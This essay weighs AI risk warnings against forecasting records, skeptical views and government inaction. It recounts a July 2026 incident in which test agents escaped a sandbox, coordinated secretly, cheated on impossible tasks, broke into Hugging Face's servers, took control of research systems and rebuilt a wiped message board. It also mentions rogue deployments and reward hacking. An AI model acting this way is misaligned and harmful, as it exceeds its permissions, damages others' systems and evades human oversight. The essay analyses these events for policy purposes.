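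Officials should be required to answer warnings but not to prepare for every one, because preparing for false alarms wastes resources. They may still write empty replies, and a written refusal to prepare doesn't protect anyone. But the requirement would force someone to decide and to record the reasons before anyone knew the outcome. If the danger later arrived, an inquiry could see why officials had not prepared for it.

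## Whether the explanation fits artificial intelligence

By the autumn of 2026, some of the most prominent warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) came from the heads of companies that sell it. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow down, partly because AI systems were speeding up the development of their own successors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him, according to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026).

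In *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, the columnist Thomas Friedman writes that the biggest disasters he has covered, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Covid-19, shared "a failure of imagination". He grants that experts had prepared for such events in theory, but doubts that many had really imagined what happened. With AI, he would rather raise a false alarm than be caught unprepared again.

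### The comparison with Foch

Another version of the argument compares today's leaders with Foch, who supposedly dismissed the aeroplane as a sport. It has four steps:

1. Early AI systems were clumsy and amusing.
2. AI will become much more capable, and some of its uses will be harmful.
3. Leaders judge AI by the systems they have already seen.
4. Their institutions will therefore be unprepared.

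The argument does not depend on whether Foch really made the remark.

Few people would dispute the first step. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman recalls that in 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky called programs like ChatGPT a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", and an essay in the New Yorker compared ChatGPT to a blurry copy of the web. Chomsky is not a very close match for Foch, though, because he objected to the kind of machine ChatGPT was, and a better version would not necessarily have changed his mind.

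### Forecasts and results

If people judge AI by what they have seen, their forecasts of its progress should be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and later scores them, has tested this several times. In 2022 it ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities both groups gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

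| Test | What it measures | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

One result that a forecaster thought unlikely proves little. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the three results gives a chance of about 1 in 740 that all three would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 43. Those figures assume that the results were independent, but the same advances in language models raised all three scores. The forecasters may therefore have made one large mistake about the speed of progress rather than three separate ones.

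Experts made a similar mistake in a later survey. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

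Some newer forecasts also look cautious. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, starts from 1.5 hours at 80 per cent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030.

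Those two answers do not fit together well, because the experts' forecast for 2030 requires growth to slow, which they may have had good reasons to expect. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 is a little more than one doubling in well under a year, and at that rate the length would reach 8 hours in 2027. Even if it grew by the same number of hours each month instead of doubling, it would reach 8 hours in 2028, which was the superforecasters' median answer. The median member of the public said 2037.

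Other forecasters have not underestimated AI's test scores. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on the companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, found that her own predictions for the same year were slightly too high on test scores and far too low on revenue. People who follow AI closely enough to fill in such a survey may have corrected the earlier mistake.

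*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, made by the heads of AI companies. Experts' underestimates of AI's progress on tests do not prove the company heads right about the future, because the panel could be too cautious by several years and the company heads could still be exaggerating.

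The forecasts also come from specialists and practised forecasters, not from ministers or generals. They make it plausible that leaders who pay less attention to AI will underestimate it more, but they do not measure what those leaders expect.

### A long record of overpromising

An official who had followed AI for decades would have had good reason to discount the latest promises. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early learning program that took about fifty attempts to learn to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it eventually to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. This early demonstration led people to expect too much of the technology, the opposite of the effect the Wrights' aeroplane had.

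Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the British government's research council in 1973 and found that no part of it had produced the major impact its supporters had promised. The council then cut most of its funding for AI research. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

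These examples are hand-picked, as are the famous wrong dismissals, but doubting AI was still reasonable for most of the field's history. An official who accepted Lighthill's verdict would have judged the field fairly well for thirty years.

The risk is that the official stops checking. AI has improved gradually enough for yearly checks to be useful, as they were for the French army's aeroplanes. Anyone who tried the best available chatbot each autumn from 2022 could have seen, without special foresight, that Lighthill's verdict was out of date.

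### AI as a normal technology

More careful skeptics accept that AI is improving quickly but question how quickly the rest of the world will change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, some people start using the products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. A jump in test scores shows progress only in the methods. The last stage is usually the slowest, because it depends on how fast people, firms and laws can change. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been and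 gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around many small motors, which took about forty years.

Under this account, AI meets the definition of a transformative technology, but institutions have much more time. If AI spreads over decades, governments can correct problems as they appear instead of having to imagine them all beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to focus on resilience, such as better defences against computer attacks, rather than on restricting who may build powerful AI. The Cato Institute's *The AI Future* also expects a decade or more of adjustment, and criticises predictions of both doom and utopia for leaving ordinary people with nothing to do.

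AI revenue grew faster than close observers expected, which is some evidence against the slow view. The evidence is weak because companies can pay for AI systems long before they reorganise around them, as the factory owners did with motors.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that more data may not settle the matter. It divides the participants into "transformationalists", who think continued AI development is bound to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. It argues that the two camps disagree less about AI itself than about how technologies develop, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether intelligence has to be biological. It places the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists. It also points out that believing in the transformation makes people race to achieve it first, so the belief can have effects whether or not it is true.

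The choice of historical comparison affects how soon people expect AI to matter. Someone who compares it to the aeroplane of 1910 expects it to matter in war within five years, while someone who compares it to the electric motor expects to wait forty. Neither comparison is evidence about AI. Even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, a dangerous system can do harm without being widely used, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026 with a model it had never released.

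### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that work through a job step by step using computer tools. Each agent was supposed to stay in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

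Three outside researchers examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that the test's designers had not realised were impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat instead.

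According to METR, the agents mainly attacked Hugging Face to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They had already discovered how to produce the correct answers, but acted as if the scorer would also check how they had got them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR's account has limits. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of July. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, which were too long for people to go through. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note.

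People had foreseen much of this. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems may find an unintended way to score well. In an example from OpenAI, a program that was meant to win a boat race instead kept circling to collect the same targets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

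There had also been smaller incidents, including 25 in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) in which an agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. None of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR judged that routine monitoring could catch all such behaviour "if applied".

OpenAI already had a system that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the system on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the evaluations in the July test. It also left out other protections that it gives to customers, because it wanted to find out what the models could do. Engineers had tested the sandbox, which was designed on the assumption that agents with separate tasks would stay separate.

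NASA made a similar mistake before the Apollo fire, when it had a procedure for a fire in orbit but none for a fire on the launch pad. OpenAI focused its safeguards on protecting the public and had fewer in the laboratory, where the models worked with fewer restraints on tasks that rewarded breaking into systems. In both cases, people had thought about the danger where they expected it to occur.

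OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and unintentionally wiped the message board. The people in charge did not know what the board was or how much it mattered. The tests resumed, and the agents soon built another. OpenAI connected the activity with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

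Not passing on the May report was an information failure, much like the CIA's handling of the two hijackers in Malaysia. The decision of 27 June is harder to classify without knowing what the staff thought they were seeing. They may have underestimated the danger because they were familiar with agents cheating but not with agents organising. OpenAI found earlier cases of unauthorised cooperation in its training records only when it looked for them afterwards. This suggests, though it does not prove, that nobody had seriously considered many agents working together.

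Some of OpenAI's conclusions depend on hindsight. It says its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack, but it is describing its current system, which it improved using the incident. A fairer test would use the version that existed in July. The technical report quoted by Axios says the early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's own summary makes the much stronger admission that they "should" have.

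### Warnings since 1960

The general danger was described long before any of these companies existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in the journal *Science* about a draughts program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the man who wrote it. Wiener argued that people react slowly, so a fast machine might do irreversible damage before anyone understood what it was doing. He concluded that people should make sure the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what people have put into it.

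The behavior of the agents in July 2026 partly supports both men's views. OpenAI had given the agents the goal of passing the test, and they pursued it in a way nobody wanted, faster than the staff could follow.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good added the idea that now worries Amodei. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it would more likely than not arrive before 2000, which was another failed forecast.

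Ideas like these have been in print for sixty years, so it is hard to argue that nobody has conceived of the danger. If anything, governments have several imagined futures to choose from. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifestos from rival groups, including "accelerationists" and people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and argues that such visions influence what governments prioritize.

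People inside the companies routinely discuss the danger. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks says senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones.

### Why people who are worried carry on

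If AI companies mean their warnings, it seems strange that they keep building. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, attributed this to competition. Each company fears that if it slows down, a rival company or country will get ahead.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that several companies together create a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If one company stops, the others continue and the risk falls only to 9 per cent, while the company that stopped loses its business. If they all stop, the risk falls to 2 per cent. A director who believed these figures might keep going and call on everyone to slow down together, which is roughly what Amodei has done. He has already imagined the disaster, so he needs an agreement that the other companies will keep rather than a better imagination.

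Cynics explain the same behaviour differently. The Irish Times mentions suspicions that the companies want a comfortable cartel, weak rules of their own instead of strict ones from outside, or relief from a ruinously expensive race. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, regards the warnings as the latest in a long series of apocalyptic scares and thinks they keep investors interested. A company head who warns of disaster and keeps building could be sincere or cynical, and the warning alone does little to show which.

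Actions that bring a company expense or delay are better evidence than essays. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and held back its largest planned run, which it says caused significant expense and delay. It now also requires staff who receive the most serious kind of alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule would have put more pressure on the staff who decided on 27 June that the test could continue. These are OpenAI's own statements, however, and a company in trouble has an interest in looking responsible.

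Competition between countries works in much the same way. Chatham House, the London research institute, argues that the race between the United States and China is preventing them from building institutions to deal with shared risks. Both governments are competing for an AI so capable that nobody could match its owner's advantage. They can evidently imagine a transformative technology, and doing so makes them hurry to build it.

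### Governments and the evidence dilemma

President Trump said in September that the dangers Amodei described "won't happen", and stressed that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*. Friedman, citing his colleagues at the New York Times, reports that people close to Trump say he fears a slowdown in AI would crash the stock market and bring on a recession. If these unnamed sources are right, Trump has weighed the economic harm of a slowdown against a danger he prefers not to discuss. That is closer to a failure to act than to a failure of imagination, although his remark, taken alone, resembles that of the FBI agent who said nobody was going to fly a plane into the World Trade Center.

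Other officials responded more actively. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would not shield AI companies from liability. Alabama's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI about the attack, Axios reports, and other states told the company to preserve its records. Friedman had hoped that Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping later in September would produce a joint plan to defend power grids and water systems, but the American government announced only a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue.

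Governments do have a respectable reason to hesitate. The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 by a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, AI may improve too suddenly for them to prepare. Careful studies take months or years, and companies have often replaced the systems being studied before researchers finish.

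The dilemma is harder for some dangers than for others. After July 2026, governments had good evidence that AI agents can break out of a test and attack other people's computers. Doing nothing about that would be a failure to act rather than a failure of imagination. There is much less evidence on whether AI could kill everyone, and people who have thought hard about it disagree widely. A government that declines to halt the whole industry on present evidence may be making a reasonable decision, even if it later proves wrong.

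When a warning may be a false alarm, cheap measures are easier to justify than expensive ones. Amodei and Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees, and The Indian Express suggests making this compulsory. It would cost little compared with stopping development, and the evaluators might hear about something like the May sightings before the next attack. Another approach is to look for policies worth having however AI develops. *AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes five possible courses, from a plateau to a runaway acceleration, and warns that a government that bets everything on one will be unprepared for the rest.

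Concentrating on the most frightening possibility could also mean neglecting more ordinary problems. British officials made this kind of mistake in the 1930s, when they planned for mass burials but hardly at all for homelessness. In Prospect's *Letters* (2026), Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch complains that talk of an apocalypse distracts from harm that AI already does. She cites facial recognition that wrongly identifies shoppers as thieves and software that wrongly flags benefit claimants as possible frauds. Another correspondent, Paul Dixon, replies that the warnings from inside the industry still deserve attention, and that independent institutions should do the regulating.

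Governments may wait for a disaster whatever experts advise. According to Chatham House, international rules have rarely come from foresight alone. Experts had long understood the dangers of nuclear accidents and fragile banks, but governments agreed on serious measures only after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986 and the financial crisis of 2008. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", led the company to change its own procedures, but it killed nobody, and most people using the internet that week would not have noticed anything wrong.
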